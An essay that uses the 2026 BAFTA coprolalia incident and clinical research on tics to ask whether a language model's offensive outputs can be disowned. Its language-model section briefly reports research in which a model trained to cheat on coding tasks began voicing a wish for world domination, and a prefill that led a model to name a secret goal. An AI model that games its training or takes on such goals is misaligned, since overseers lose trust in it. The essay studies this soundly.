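# Whether a language model's offensive words can be disowned as involuntary, as in coprolalia

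## The coprolalia disclaimer and the question it raises about language models

Coprolalia is the unintended utterance of obscene, profane or insulting words. It is best known as a symptom of Tourette syndrome, a neurodevelopmental condition that causes tics, which are sudden, repeated movements or sounds that a person does not choose in the ordinary way, though some people can hold them back for a time. Only a minority of people with Tourette syndrome have coprolalia. Clinicians and patient organisations offer a standard disclaimer that the words do not reflect what the person thinks. When a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces a slur or an insult, can anyone disown the words in the same way, or are they evidence of what the model believes or tends to do?

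### The BAFTA ceremony of February 2026

The disclaimer reached an unusually large audience on 22 February 2026, at the British Academy of Film and Television Arts (BAFTA) film awards in London. One guest was John Davidson, a campaigner with Tourette syndrome whose life is the subject of the film *I Swear*. He shouted a racial slur against Black people while Michael B. Jordan and Delroy Lindo, two Black actors from *Sinners*, were presenting the award for visual effects. The BBC left the word in its broadcast, which began two hours later, and did not cut it from its streaming service until the next day, according to Michigan Public's *BAFTAs apologize after guest with Tourette syndrome uses racial slur during ceremony* (2026).

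Hannah Beachler, the production designer of *Sinners*, said she heard the slur twice more that evening, once directed at her (Harrison, 2026, *Black Hollywood Figures Condemn BAFTAs’ Handling of Racial Slur from Tourette’s Activist*). Davidson later told *Variety* that he had shouted perhaps ten different offensive words, including "boring" and "paedophile" (Garnsworthy, *John Davidson*).

The statements came the next day. BAFTA (2026) apologised to the two actors and everyone else affected, and wrote that tics are unintentional and "in no way a reflection" of what a person believes. The Tourette Association of America's *TAA Statement on the 2026 BAFTA Awards* (2026) made the same point about beliefs and values, and added that the hurt to those who hear such words "cannot be minimized". TheWrap's *Tourette’s Advocate John Davidson Says He Is ‘Mortified’* (2026) carries Davidson's own statement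 that he was mortified if anyone took his tics "to be intentional or to carry any meaning". He went further in *Variety*, saying that what people hear him shout "is the opposite of what I believe".

Some viewers did not accept this and thought the slur revealed Davidson's real beliefs. Science Focus' *What Tourette’s really tells us about intrusive thoughts* (2026) describes and disputes this reaction. The actor Jamie Foxx commented on Instagram that Davidson had meant it. This reading was tempting because the word fitted the scene. A slur against Black people, shouted while two Black men are on stage, sounds like a remark about them, not just noise as a stray obscenity would. In *The BAFTA Tourette racial slur controversy, explained* (2026), Zito, a sociologist who has Tourette syndrome, answers that a tic can suit its setting and still be involuntary. She gives the example of a person who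 shouts "I have a gun!" when the police stop him.

### From the word to the attitude

The viewers who took the slur for Davidson's opinion were drawing an inference that people draw all day long. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Davidson uttered the slur.
2. The slur expresses contempt for Black people. That is its conventional use, whoever says it.
3. A person who utters a word that expresses an attitude is expressing an attitude of his own.
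4. So Davidson holds Black people in contempt.

Nobody disputes step 1. BAFTA plainly accepted step 2, since it called the word "profoundly offensive" and apologised for it. The disclaimer rejects step 3 when the words are a tic. People usually take that step for granted because speakers normally choose their words to fit what they think. But it is only a generalisation, and everybody already allows other exceptions, such as an actor who plays a bigot or a witness who repeats in court what an attacker shouted.

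Removing step 3 leaves the conclusion unsupported but does not make it false. A man with coprolalia could also be a racist, and his tics would not be evidence either way. Davidson goes further when he says that the word is the opposite of what he believes, and that claim needs other support, such as his sincere statements and his conduct over the years. Likewise, showing that an output is no evidence of bigotry in a language model does not show that the model is free of bigotry, though a company that has argued for the weaker claim may be tempted to advertise that its model is not bigoted.

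Step 3 moves directly from uttering words to endorsing them. To utter words is to produce them. To assert something is to put it forward as true, so that hearers may rely on it and ask for reasons. To endorse what one's words express is to mean it, as a sincere speaker does. A liar asserts what he does not endorse. An actor utters lines that are assertions inside the play, but asserts nothing to the audience. A slur shouted on its own is not an assertion, since it states nothing that could be true or false, but a speaker who means it endorses the contempt that goes with the word.

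Emma McNally, who runs the British charity Tourettes Action, distinguished between saying something and endorsing it. TheWrap's *Tourette’s Experts Agree There’s No Easy Answer to John Davidson’s BAFTAs Outburst* (2026) quotes her as saying that people with Tourette syndrome can say things they "do not mean, do not endorse". Davidson's remark that his tics carry no meaning should be understood the same way. The word he shouted kept its ordinary meaning, which is why it hurt, but by his account he did not mean it.

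### What disowning can deny

Here, disowning an utterance means denying that it expresses the attitudes of whoever produced it. People who disown words often want to deny more than this, for example that anyone intended the words, that they express a belief, or that anyone is responsible for them. In its statement, BAFTA touched on all of these but treated them differently.

An actor can intend every word of a part without believing any of it. Someone who loses his temper and blurts out what he had resolved to keep to himself may also reveal what he thinks without intending to. The sceptical viewers saw Davidson in roughly this second way, as a man whose guard had slipped, so showing that he did not intend the shout is not enough to answer them. Jess Thom, a performer who has Tourette syndrome, writes in Touretteshero's *BAFTA Fallout* that there is an "absolute" difference between words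 that come out involuntarily and words that the speaker means. That is right as far as it goes, but it leaves out involuntary remarks that reveal the speaker's beliefs. Ruling out that explanation for tics requires clinical evidence that they do not draw on a person's beliefs in the way that an angry outburst does.

Responsibility is a separate matter from intention and belief. In the same statement that denied both on Davidson's behalf, BAFTA took "full responsibility" for putting its guests in a difficult situation. An outside review later found weak planning and early warning signs that nobody had escalated, but no malicious intent among the organisers. In April the board of BAFTA (2026) accepted these findings and conceded that its duty of care had fallen short. TheWrap's *BAFTAs N-Word Incident Deemed a ‘Clear Breach’ of BBC Editorial Standards* (2026) reports that the BBC's complaints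 unit similarly found that airing the slur was a genuine mistake and also a clear breach of standards. The unit believed it was a mistake partly because the same team had caught and cut another use of the word, shouted at the actor Wunmi Mosaku within ten minutes of the first.

The actor Wendell Pierce thought the discussion of motives came too early, writing that the insult to Jordan and Lindo took priority whatever the reason for the slur. One can agree with Pierce about the apology and with Davidson about his own beliefs, because these are separate questions.

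A person with tics may take on some responsibility without accepting the words as their own. Thom considers it wrong to hold anyone responsible for tics that do not reflect their views, yet she writes that when she attended the BAFTAs in 2023 she was "the one taking the risk of causing offence". Davidson left the auditorium early when he saw the distress he was causing. He then approached the studio behind *Sinners* because he wanted to apologise in person to the actors and to Beachler, according to Dawn's *Tourette’s activist John Davidson explains involuntary outburst at BAFTAs, apologises to presenters* (2026). Wilkinson's *I Swear leads charge for Scottish BAFTAs* (2026) reported that he proposed to watch the BAFTA Scotland awards later in the year by video link from a separate room. Davidson can choose where to sit and whom to apologise to without conceding that he meant the slur.

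### How a language model produces words

Suppose a chatbot answers a harmless question with a slur against the user's group, as chatbots have occasionally done, and the company behind it announces that the output does not reflect the model's views. The first two steps of the inference still hold, because the words are on the screen and they demean the people they conventionally demean. Step 3 is again doubtful. But the grounds for rejecting it in Davidson's case were facts about tics, which cannot be applied to a machine without further argument. Any grounds for rejecting it here must come from how the model works.

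A language model is a large neural network that predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It takes in the text so far and computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A paragraph takes a hundred or more of these rounds.

Developers first train the network to predict text, using an enormous body of books, news articles, computer code and forum discussions. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the result, a base model, which has had no other training. In one of the paper's examples, a base model receives the opening of a story in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The model continues with David writing her a lukewarm reference. To do this well,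 the network has to keep track of what both characters want, but no reader would take David's disloyalty for the model's own view of how to treat a colleague. By the same reasoning, a base model that continues an abusive forum thread with more abuse has mainly shown that it recognises the kind of thread it is in.

Post-training is the later stage that makes a base model answer as an assistant of a certain character. Developers give the network dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", and adjust it to make helpful and accurate replies more probable and harmful ones less so. The network still produces one token after another. On the account that Marks and colleagues favour, post-training mostly changes the persona, the character the model speaks as. They think that a base model can simulate many personas and that post-training selects and refines one of them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*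 (2026) defines a persona as whatever persists across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has a single persona. The paper presents the idea that models learn to simulate personas as a hypothesis, and raises the concern that post-training may build the assistant out of fragments of many people's personas and so bring in values that nobody chose.

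If this account is correct, training involves something like the viewers' inference. Teaching a network to give a certain reply shifts it towards the sort of character who would give that reply. *The persona selection model*, a short companion piece from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes how researchers trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks and it also began to express a desire for world domination. This did not happen when they explicitly asked for the cheating during training. The piece compares a child who learns to bully with a child who learns to play a bully in a school play. In both settings, the act is evidence of character only if nobody asked for it.

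An instance is one run of a model together with the text in its context. A company may have thousands of instances of the same model running at once, and one of them can produce a slur while the rest do not. A prefill is text that someone else places in the model's own turn, as if the model had written it. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and prefilled its reply with a line of private reasoning about taking care not to reveal a secret goal. The model then gave the goal as making paperclips. The researchers find it very implausible that post-training had given Claude this aim, and they point out that it is a stock motive for machines in stories about AI takeover. Their prefill introduced the idea of a secret goal, and the model continued the text the way such stories usually go.

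### Whose words, and whose attitudes

When a language model produces offensive words, it is unclear whose attitudes are at issue, which was never in doubt with Davidson. Marks and colleagues think it "fraught" to attribute beliefs or values to the network, but sensible to attribute them to the characters it simulates, much as one can discuss the psychology of Hamlet. They leave open whether the characters' attitudes are the only ones involved. The network may be like a simulation engine that merely works out what the Assistant would do, or it may have aims of its own and use the Assistant as a mask. Some people would deny that either the network or the character has beliefs.

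A company that disowns a slur on its model's behalf could therefore mean that the model has beliefs and the slur doesn't express them, which is what Davidson says of himself. Or it could mean that the model has no beliefs for any output to express. That would make the disclaimer true, but it would apply to the model's courteous outputs too, so the company could not cite the model's professions of respect for everyone as a sign of what it really thinks.

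The grammatical form of a sentence also does little to settle whether a model's words can be disowned. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model in charge of a vending-machine business that told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The message was grammatically an assertion, but the model had no blazer to wear, and they trace the message to the human characters on which the network draws. When a user asks for a translation of an insult, or for a villain's dialogue, the model utters the words much as an actor would, and the request explains them. A slur that nobody asked for is a harder case, because Davidson's defenders can separate his tics from his ordinary speech, whereas a model generates the slur and the apology after it by the same token-by-token procedure.

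An offensive output might also show a disposition, which does not depend on belief. A disposition is a stable tendency to produce a kind of output across a stated range of situations. A company could be right that its model believes nothing and still have released a system that insults one user in every thousand. Nobody at the BAFTAs disowned Davidson's disposition. Before the ceremony, the organisers told the audience that he was in the room and that they might hear strong language, which they did.

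## How coprolalia works and what supports the claim that the words are not meant

Clinicians tend to say without qualification that the words are not meant. In *Understanding Coprophenomena*, a short guide to coprolalia and related symptoms, Rudge (2022) writes that coprolalia "does NOT reflect the person's thoughts or beliefs". She then says that the reason for coprolalia is still unknown. Both statements may be true, but if the reason is unknown, one may wonder how anybody knows that the words are not meant. Most of the evidence comes from research on tics in general, of which shouted obscenities are a small part.

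### From urge to relief

Most adolescents and adults with tics feel a premonitory urge, an uncomfortable sensation that precedes a tic and is relieved by it. Wohlgemuth, Watson and colleagues reviewed 155 studies of this urge in *Premonitory urge in tic disorders* (2025). People describe it as tension, pressure, an itch, or energy that has to get out. They often feel it near the muscles that are about to move, though the urge before a vocal tic is more often diffuse. In one large sample, people recalled first noticing their urges at about age ten, about three years after their tics began.

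As the urge builds, the person can often hold the tic back, but this can intensify the urge. In a sample of 50 people, 88% said that the urge grew stronger if something kept them from making a movement. Hashemiyoon, Kuhn and Visser-Vandewalle (2016), in *Putting the Pieces Together in Gilles de la Tourette Syndrome*, add that tics often return with greater force after a period of suppression. The urge usually subsides once the tic comes out. Of 122 older adolescents and adults in another of the reviewed studies, 85% agreed that the sensation then goes away, at least for a little while.

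Researchers have also measured this sequence in real time. In one experiment, 16 adults with Tourette syndrome moved a slider to show how strong their urge was from moment to moment, while two observers recorded their tics. The urge tended to rise before a tic and fall after it, whether or not the participants were trying to suppress their tics. The pattern was less consistent in a similar experiment with 11 people. For seven of them, the urge increased in the second after a tic, and for six of those seven it subsided only four to nine seconds later.

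Zamboni, Federico and colleagues (2026), in *From urge to action*, treat the cycle as a form of learning. Relief rewards the tic, so the same sensation becomes more likely to bring on the same tic next time. If they are right, a word can become a tic without the person agreeing with it, as long as saying it brings relief. They concede that it is uncertain whether the urge triggers the tic or the same disturbance in the brain produces both.

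That disturbance probably lies in loops that run from the cortex through the basal ganglia and thalamus and back. The basal ganglia are clusters of cells deep in the brain that help select one action and suppress competing ones. On the usual account, they suppress too little in Tourette syndrome, so fragments of unwanted action get through. Wohlgemuth and colleagues found that the urge itself was most strongly linked to the insula, which registers the state of the body, and to the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements.

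The evidence for weak inhibition is mixed, according to Kurvits, Martino and Ganos (2020), in *Clinical Features That Evoke the Concept of Disinhibition in Tourette Syndrome*. People with the syndrome do slightly worse than others on tests of inhibition, with a wider gap on verbal tasks than on purely motor ones. But the post-mortem evidence for missing inhibitory cells comes from five patients with long histories of medication, and some physiological measures show normal or stronger inhibition.

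Tics that consist of words may also involve limbic structures, which process emotion and motivation, according to *Simple and Complex Phonic Tics in Tourette Syndrome* (Baizabal-Carvallo and Jankovic, 2025). It describes an experiment in which abnormal though inconsistent activity in such structures preceded the sounds that monkeys made. Such activity would be weak evidence that a person with coprolalia feels the contempt a slur expresses, because swear words carry an emotional charge for nearly everyone, including people who detest them. *I swear it's not Tourette's!* (Müller-Vahl, Nilles and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has yet demonstrated a neural signature specific to coprolalia.

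### Between voluntary and involuntary

Many people with tics describe them as at least partly voluntary. In two of the studies that Wohlgemuth and colleagues reviewed, 71% and 67% of participants regarded their tics as voluntary responses to their urges. Hashemiyoon and colleagues report that over 90% of people with tics say they respond at least partly voluntarily. They compare a tic to a sneeze, which a person can feel coming and stifle if necessary, and ask whether a voluntary response to an involuntary sensation is truly voluntary when the sensation is irresistible. They prefer the term "unvoluntary", which describes something a person does under pressure from a sensation that he did not choose and cannot resist indefinitely.

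Brain recordings have not settled whether tics are involuntary. In the second or so before people make a movement they have decided on, electrodes on the scalp pick up a slow build-up of activity called the readiness potential. Recordings of spontaneous tics lack its early phase and often the later one too, whereas patients who imitate their tics on purpose do show it. But some movements that people make in response to an outside cue also lack the potential, so its absence doesn't prove that a tic bypasses ordinary decision-making. The urge to tic may be acting as an internal cue. *We Move or Are We Moved?* (Virameteekul and Bhidayasiri, 2022) describes later work that supports this reading, which found a brief signal that began 100 to 200 milliseconds before the tic and resembled the one before a cued voluntary movement. The early recordings were also of simple tics, and shouting a word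 is a far more complicated act.

An adult with coprolalia frequently knows that a word is coming, and may know which word, so the popular description of the words as unconscious fits this evidence badly. *Myoclonus and other jerky movement disorders* states that tics do not surprise the person who has them, because they feel an urge first. But young children often report no urge, and in the sample of 50 mentioned above, 92% had urges but only 35% had them before every tic. People may also echo another person's words without being aware of it.

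The other description, that the person has no control at all, does not match what most patients report. Most of the teenagers in *I'm not being rude, I'd want somebody normal*, a study of how adolescents see classmates with Tourette syndrome, believed it and concluded that their classmates were not to blame. In *New Insights into Clinical Characteristics of Gilles de la Tourette Syndrome*, Sambrani, Jakubovski and Müller-Vahl (2016) analysed interviews with 1,032 patients at a German clinic, and 85% of those who answered said that they could suppress their tics. The share rose from 57% among children under eight to 93% among adults over nineteen. In every age group, more people said they could suppress their tics than said they noticed an urge beforehand, so some manage it without any warning. Their control is temporary, and *Mapping Gilles de la Tourette syndrome through the distress and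 relief* stresses how much distress it causes them.

The claim that people with coprolalia don't mean the words does not depend on their having no control. Someone who gives in to an urge may well be acting on purpose, but the purpose is to end the discomfort, and the opinion that the word would normally express plays no part. Similarly, a mourner who scratches a mosquito bite during a funeral acts voluntarily but expresses no view of the deceased. Well-meaning people who defend the disclaimer by saying that there is no control make it easy to refute, since anyone who has seen a person with coprolalia sit quietly through a meeting will conclude that the words are deliberate. How much control people have matters a good deal for what others can fairly ask of them, such as leaving a room in time, but much less for whether they mean the word.

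### How common it is and how it sounds

*Coprophenomena in Tourette syndrome* (Freeman, Zinner and colleagues, 2009) covers 597 consecutive new patients at 15 sites in seven countries. Coprolalia had occurred at some time in 18.5% of them, more often in males (19.3%) than in females (14.6%). It began at about age eleven on average, five years after the first tics. The paper's definition, which Müller-Vahl and colleagues quote, includes obscene, profane and racially or ethnically insulting content, but only if it is "not expressed out of immediate anger or frustration" and not used solely for emphasis.

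The proviso excludes angry outbursts, in which people sometimes blurt out what they think. It also makes the disclaimer true partly by definition. If a man with Tourette syndrome shouts a slur in a quarrel because he is furious, the slur is not coprolalia. A clinician must therefore form some view of why a person said a word before classifying it, and a diagnosis of Tourette syndrome does not explain every offensive thing the person says.

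Other estimates range from 4% to 74%. Recent studies of patients in Canada and France found coprolalia in 5% of children and 8% of adults, while Sambrani and colleagues found it in 24% of their sample. They explain their high figure by noting that their specialist clinic attracts complicated cases, that nearly half the patients were adults, and that the interviewer asked every patient about the symptom directly. Baizabal-Carvallo and Jankovic note that patients and relatives sometimes deny the symptom out of shame, so asking directly may still miss some cases.

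Other conditions also make a large difference. *An international perspective on Tourette syndrome* (2000), which used a database of 3,500 patients, found that coprolalia was common only in people who had another disorder, such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A later British study found it in 39% of such patients and in none of those with tics alone. Culture may also matter. A comparison of 35 patients in Britain with 35 in the United Arab Emirates found rates of 25.7% and 8.6%, though in groups this small, a few more or fewer cases would change the rates considerably.

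The utterance is usually a single word, according to the Tourette Association of America, although phrases and sentences occur. English-speaking patients most often say ordinary four-letter words. The content is typically sexual or scatological, though racist words also occur. Müller-Vahl and colleagues summarise a British team's 1984 description of 53 patients, who uttered the words in a loud, sharp tone unlike their otherwise normal speech. In conversation the words usually came in the pauses between sentences, and patients often tried to soften them with euphemisms or thinly disguised invented words. They swore mainly at home or in public lavatories, which suggests that many were holding the words in elsewhere. Some people only think the words and never say them, which clinicians call mental coprolalia.

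A word like this is separate from the conversation, as a cough would be. The speaker finishes one sentence, blurts out an obscenity, and goes on to the next sentence. Nothing said before or after gives the word a target or a point, and few listeners who know about the condition would mistake it for a remark.

### Insults that fit the situation

Some utterances sound like remarks. The first patient with coprolalia in the medical literature, a French noblewoman whose case appeared in 1825, barked and cursed, but she also uttered blunt, unfavourable judgements of other people. Some later writers class these judgements separately, as non-obscene socially inappropriate symptoms. According to Kurvits and colleagues, coprolalia is typically purposeless, whereas these other symptoms are responses to something in the surroundings, such as a particular person.

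Such symptoms are common, at least as urges. In 2013 Eddy and Cavanna reported on 60 adults with Tourette syndrome, of whom 40 had at least one such symptom or the urge to it. According to a summary by Müller-Vahl and colleagues, 44% reported insults about things like height, weight, race, appearance, intelligence or body odour, and 38% reported other remarks, such as shouting "bomb" or criticising the food in a restaurant. These figures include urges that people never acted on, so they don't measure how many patients actually insult others. They do show that what these people say, or feel the urge to say, depends on where they are and who is with them.

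Freeman and colleagues' definition of coprolalia includes racial insults, while Eddy and Cavanna list insults about race among the socially inappropriate symptoms. A slur that someone shouts at the people it demeans, as at the BAFTA ceremony, is therefore hard to classify, and we cannot assume that it is purposeless, as ordinary coprolalia is.

The sceptic is right that a meaningless discharge could not be tailored to who was in the room, so what the person perceives must have some influence on which word comes out. A shout about a man's weight is good evidence that the speaker has noticed it, but inferring contempt requires another premise. Anyone who has grown up with a language knows the worst thing to say to a particular person, even if they would never say it sincerely. If the urge is to say whatever is most forbidden at the moment, a person without prejudice will feel the urge to shout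 a slur in front of its targets about as readily as a bigot will.

A slur that fits the scene is evidence of bigotry only if bigots with coprolalia are more likely to produce it than unprejudiced people with coprolalia. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely they are, and nobody has measured it. If both groups are equally likely to produce the slur, the ratio is one, and hearing it should not change one's opinion of the speaker. If bigots are twice as likely to produce it, the slur is some evidence of bigotry, though weak evidence if few people with coprolalia are bigots.

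In some cases, however, the words follow what is forbidden and cannot reflect what the speaker believes. Eddy and Cavanna's patients reported urges to shout that they had a gun, and Zito gives the example of a person who shouts this to the police. The speaker knows that the statement is false and that it is dangerous to say there. *Gilles de la Tourette Syndrome* describes patients who reported new coughing tics during the COVID-19 pandemic, with a particular urge to cough in public. A cough expresses no opinion, yet it became a symptom when coughing in public alarmed people. These examples don't show how common such cases are, but they make it plausible that words and sounds become tics because they are taboo.

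A Polish study is harder to reconcile with the disclaimer. Grycz and Janik (2024), in *Non-Obscene Socially Inappropriate Behavior in Patients with Gilles de la Tourette Syndrome*, interviewed 365 patients or their parents and found such behaviour in 86 of the patients. They excluded single episodes and behaviour better explained by provocation or an outburst of anger. Of the 82 patients with fuller information, only five could suppress the behaviour once the urge came, ten felt less tense afterwards, and nine regarded it as a symptom of an illness. Grycz and Janik conclude that the behaviour may not be a tic, and they say most patients experience it as part of themselves.

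If that held for adults who utter racial insults, the disclaimer would be hard to defend, because those adults would not be disowning the words. But the sample was mostly children, and about half of the 82, with a mean age of ten, could not say whether the behaviour brought relief. The category included physical misbehaviour as well as remarks. A ten-year-old who sees nothing wrong with what he does has not endorsed an insult in the way an adult can. Still, the study shows that a defence based on urge and relief may not extend from ordinary coprolalia to insults that fit the situation.

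### The proposal of October 2026

Müller-Vahl and colleagues, five specialists in tic disorders, think that much of what doctors call coprolalia is not a tic. They propose that obscene or insulting utterances in a person with Tourette syndrome suggest functional tic-like behaviour in addition to the tics. This behaviour is a form of functional neurological disorder, in which people have genuine symptoms that other neurological or medical conditions do not explain. It usually starts suddenly, often after the age of twelve, and depends strongly on context. Doctors in many countries saw a wave of cases during the pandemic. Patients typically shout obscenities and insults, sometimes in long phrases and at a particular person, and some accuse themselves of sexual offences against children.

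Two of the six arguments for the proposal compare words with gestures. People with Tourette syndrome have far more motor tics than vocal ones, yet coprolalia is three to four times as common as copropraxia, the gestural equivalent. Many people have chronic motor tics without vocal ones and few have vocal tics without motor ones, yet in large cohorts no adult had copropraxia without coprolalia. If obscene words were ordinary tics, one would expect the opposite pattern. Sambrani and colleagues, in an earlier paper that Müller-Vahl co-wrote, suggested another possible explanation, that swearing is closer to normal behaviour than obscene gesturing is and so more readily turns into a tic.

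The third argument is based on prevalence. Rates of coprolalia vary enormously between countries, while the age at onset and sex ratio of Tourette syndrome vary little, as one would expect if coprolalia were a functional symptom shaped by culture and context. How much of the variation this explains depends on how much is due to differences between clinics. Even in Freeman and colleagues' study, which used one form throughout, the rate of obscene words or gestures ranged from 9.3% to 31.9% across the three largest sites.

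The fourth argument is that coprolalia is associated with self-hitting, rage, many other disorders and high severity scores, all of which are also frequent in functional patients. But the older view, that coprolalia is a feature of severe Tourette syndrome, predicts much the same associations. Müller-Vahl and colleagues also overstate the support from one of the studies they cite. In that study, Baizabal-Carvallo and Jankovic mention rage and forced touching in their discussion but did not measure them among their 149 patients. Their findings led them to place simple sounds and spoken words on one continuum of tics.

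The last two arguments concern insults that fit a situation. The definition of non-obscene socially inappropriate symptoms closely resembles the modern description of functional tic-like behaviour, and doctors drew it up when they believed the functional kind to be very rare. Older reports of Tourette patients also include long phrases that depend on time and place. In the 1980s, for example, a Chinese girl shouted a slogan against Zhou Enlai, the country's first premier. Müller-Vahl and colleagues assume that most specialists would now call that functional. These two arguments seem the most persuasive of the six, but they apply to elaborate and pointed utterances and do little to show that a single obscenity barked in a pause is anything other than a tic.

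The paper reports no new data and is worded as a proposal. It accepts that coprolalia can be a true tic and recommends that doctors treat prominent coprolalia as a reason for careful examination, not as proof of either diagnosis. The two diagnoses are hard to tell apart. *What distinguishes patients with mass social media-induced illness presenting with Tourette-like behavior* compared 32 functional patients with the 1,032 from the German clinic. The functional patients used more obscene and inappropriate words, but the groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported urges or could suppress their symptoms. Baizabal-Carvallo and Jankovic, by contrast, write that functional patients usually deny both. Müller-Vahl and colleagues say that no single feature of this kind is reliable, and that brain science cannot yet be used to determine which diagnosis an individual patient has.

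If they are right, "involuntary" would mean something different for many of the people the disclaimer covers. A person with an ordinary tic often says that he let it out, yet recordings of his brain lack the usual signs of a planned movement. Functional movement disorders show nearly the reverse. Virameteekul and Bhidayasiri explain that patients experience the movements as completely involuntary, although the movements have features that normally go with voluntary control. They may fade when the patient is distracted, or start at an examiner's suggestion. Current theories trace this to a disturbance in attention, expectation and the sense of being the one who acts.

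The words would then come from processes closer to those that produce ordinary speech, though the speaker might still not mean them. Someone who dreads saying a terrible thing, and keeps attending to the possibility, might be more likely to say it for that reason. A defence of that person would have to argue that the word came from expectation and fear rather than conviction, instead of blaming a faulty motor circuit unrelated to thought. Researchers have not yet shown that expectation and fear have this effect in coprolalia specifically.

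### Four grounds for the disclaimer

When clinicians say that the words are not meant, they can appeal to four kinds of evidence, and the support for them is uneven.

One claim is that the words are produced by a distinct route. For tics in general, the evidence is fairly good. It includes the cycle of urge and relief, the unusual brain activity before a tic, and the effect of drugs that act on dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers. Haloperidol, which blocks dopamine, markedly reduced tics in the 1960s, and Baizabal-Carvallo and Jankovic mention reports that coprolalia improves with aripiprazole, a newer drug that also acts on dopamine. The evidence for coprolalia itself is mostly extrapolated from simpler tics, and if the October proposal is correct, there are at least two routes.

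Another reason to think the words are not meant is that they are detached from what the person is saying. The evidence for this concerns coprolalia directly, though it comes from clinical descriptions of modest numbers of patients. It is convincing for the typical single word, because the tone is wrong, the word comes between sentences, and the conversation continues without it. Insults that fit the situation are much less detached, and these are the ones that make listeners suspect the person means them.

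Clinicians can also point out that the words conflict with the rest of the person's conduct. People with coprolalia disguise the words and hold them in, and many are mortified by them. This evidence alone is weaker than it seems, because someone who secretly held the opinion would have the same reasons to hide it and to be embarrassed when it slipped out. Stronger evidence is that the person has treated members of the insulted group well over many years, including when there was nothing to gain by it. Such evidence can be very strong, but it applies only to that person and cannot support a general claim about coprolalia.

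The best supported reason to think the words are not meant, at least in Tourette syndrome, is that they have an independently known cause. Doctors diagnose the syndrome from several motor tics and at least one vocal tic that begin before adulthood and last more than a year. Tics such as blinking and throat-clearing are enough, and they usually start years before any obscenity. Doctors therefore have a reason to expect odd, repetitive utterances from the person, whatever the content. The syndrome explains why the person has tics, but not why one of them is a slur. This reason is also weaker for functional tic-like behaviour, because one proposed set of diagnostic criteria lists frequent coprolalia as a sign. A doctor who relied on that sign would be using the words to establish the condition that is supposed to excuse them.

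No one appears to have tested directly whether coprolalic words are unrelated to attitudes. Rudge's flat statement is therefore an inference from other evidence, and is a little stronger than that evidence supports. The clinical findings support the more cautious claim that a slur of this kind gives little or no reason to attribute the opinion to the person who says it. Researchers could test the stronger claim by comparing prejudice in patients whose tics include slurs and in otherwise similar patients whose tics do not. They would need to recruit from many clinics, since coprolalia is uncommon and only some of it is racist. They would also need measures that do not depend on candour, because few people who have just apologised for shouting a slur will say that they agree with it.

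## What a slur does when nobody means it, and who answers for it

Even if a coprolalic slur reveals nothing about the speaker's opinions, it can hurt the people who hear it. In *Slurs, Pejoratives, and Hate Speech*, Popa-Wyatt (2020) lists "offensive autonomy" among the known peculiarities of slurs, meaning that they offend whatever the speaker intends or believes. Philosophers of language disagree about why. They have mostly considered bigots, who mean what they say, so a slur that nobody means is a useful test of their theories.

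### Why slurs offend

The most popular explanation is that slurs have a derogatory meaning. According to the philosophers Christopher Hom and Robert May, to apply a slur to someone is to say that he deserves to be judged badly because he belongs to a certain group. Others think that the speaker takes the group's inferiority for granted, much as "John stopped smoking" takes for granted that John used to smoke. In both versions, the word has this meaning whatever the speaker intends. An involuntary slur should therefore be as derogatory as a deliberate one, and so should a slur in a chatbot's reply, since the reply is in English no matter what wrote it.

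This account fits the chatbot better than it fits John Davidson. A model usually writes whole sentences that apply the slur to somebody. Davidson shouted a single word, which hurt people even though it ascribed nothing to anyone.

Stojnić and Lepore (2025), in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, think that no theory of this kind can succeed. They take their examples from the Harry Potter novels, in which some wizards have a vile word for those with non-magical parents. It is offensive even to use the word in denying that it applies to Hermione. The word also offends inside quotation marks, where a word's meaning normally plays no role. A speaker can use it and add, without contradicting himself, that he has nothing but respect for such wizards, whereas nobody can coherently say that John stopped smoking but never smoked. Similarly, a person can shout a slur and then say without contradiction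 that he does not mean it, but the slur still offends.

Expressivists locate the offence in what the speaker does with the word. Marques (2024) argues in *How slurs enact norms, and how to retract them* that someone who utters a slur normally commits himself to an attitude such as contempt for the group. Contempt treats people as inferior, so anger is a fitting response. But Marques holds that slurs have this force only "defeasibly", meaning that the circumstances can cancel it. Uttering a slur to relieve an urge looks like a clear case of this. If so, Davidson did not derogate anyone, and anger at him was understandable but mistaken.

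But people can be hurt without making that mistake, as the Tourette Association of America accepted. An expressivist can answer that people react to a slur before they consider who is speaking. Marques cites research suggesting that swear words reach the brain's emotional centres without first being analysed for meaning. This answer is plausible, but an expressivist who gives it concedes that part of the injury does not depend on anyone's contempt.

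In 2013 Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore proposed that slurs offend because uttering them breaks a taboo. Their theory, prohibitionism, easily explains why quoted slurs offend, since the taboo covers quotation too. It also suits coprolalia, because taboo words seem especially likely to become tics, and the same taboo would then explain both why the word came out and why it offended. People can break a rule without meaning to, as drivers do when they miss a speed limit sign, so prohibitionists should expect an unintended slur to offend. What they should expect when a machine produces one is less clear, because a machine cannot recognise a prohibition as people do. Perhaps the rule forbids the company to let its product print the word.

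Lepore has since abandoned prohibitionism, and points out in *Inflammatory Language* (2024) that many taboos produce nothing like the offence of a slur. Some believers will not pronounce the name of God, but they do not consider it a slur. The Russian Empire banned Polish and Ukrainian in the nineteenth century, but nobody came to regard Polish words as slurs. It is also more natural to think that people prohibited slurs because the words already offended. Marques objects that a prohibition does not by itself make offence reasonable, since Iran forbids women to remove their headscarves in public and nobody has good reason to take offence when they do.

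Stojnić and Lepore now attribute a slur's sting to its sound and spelling, which they call its articulation. Through a long history of abuse, certain sounds and spellings have gained painful associations, which anyone can trigger, by accident or on purpose. Some of their evidence comes from cases in which nobody used a slur. A doughnut company in Australia withdrew an advertisement that spelled "congratulations" with doughnuts in place of a letter, because part of the word then looked like a racial slur. In 2020 a lecturer in California illustrated filler words with a common Mandarin one that sounds like an English slur. Students complained, and the university replaced him on the course.

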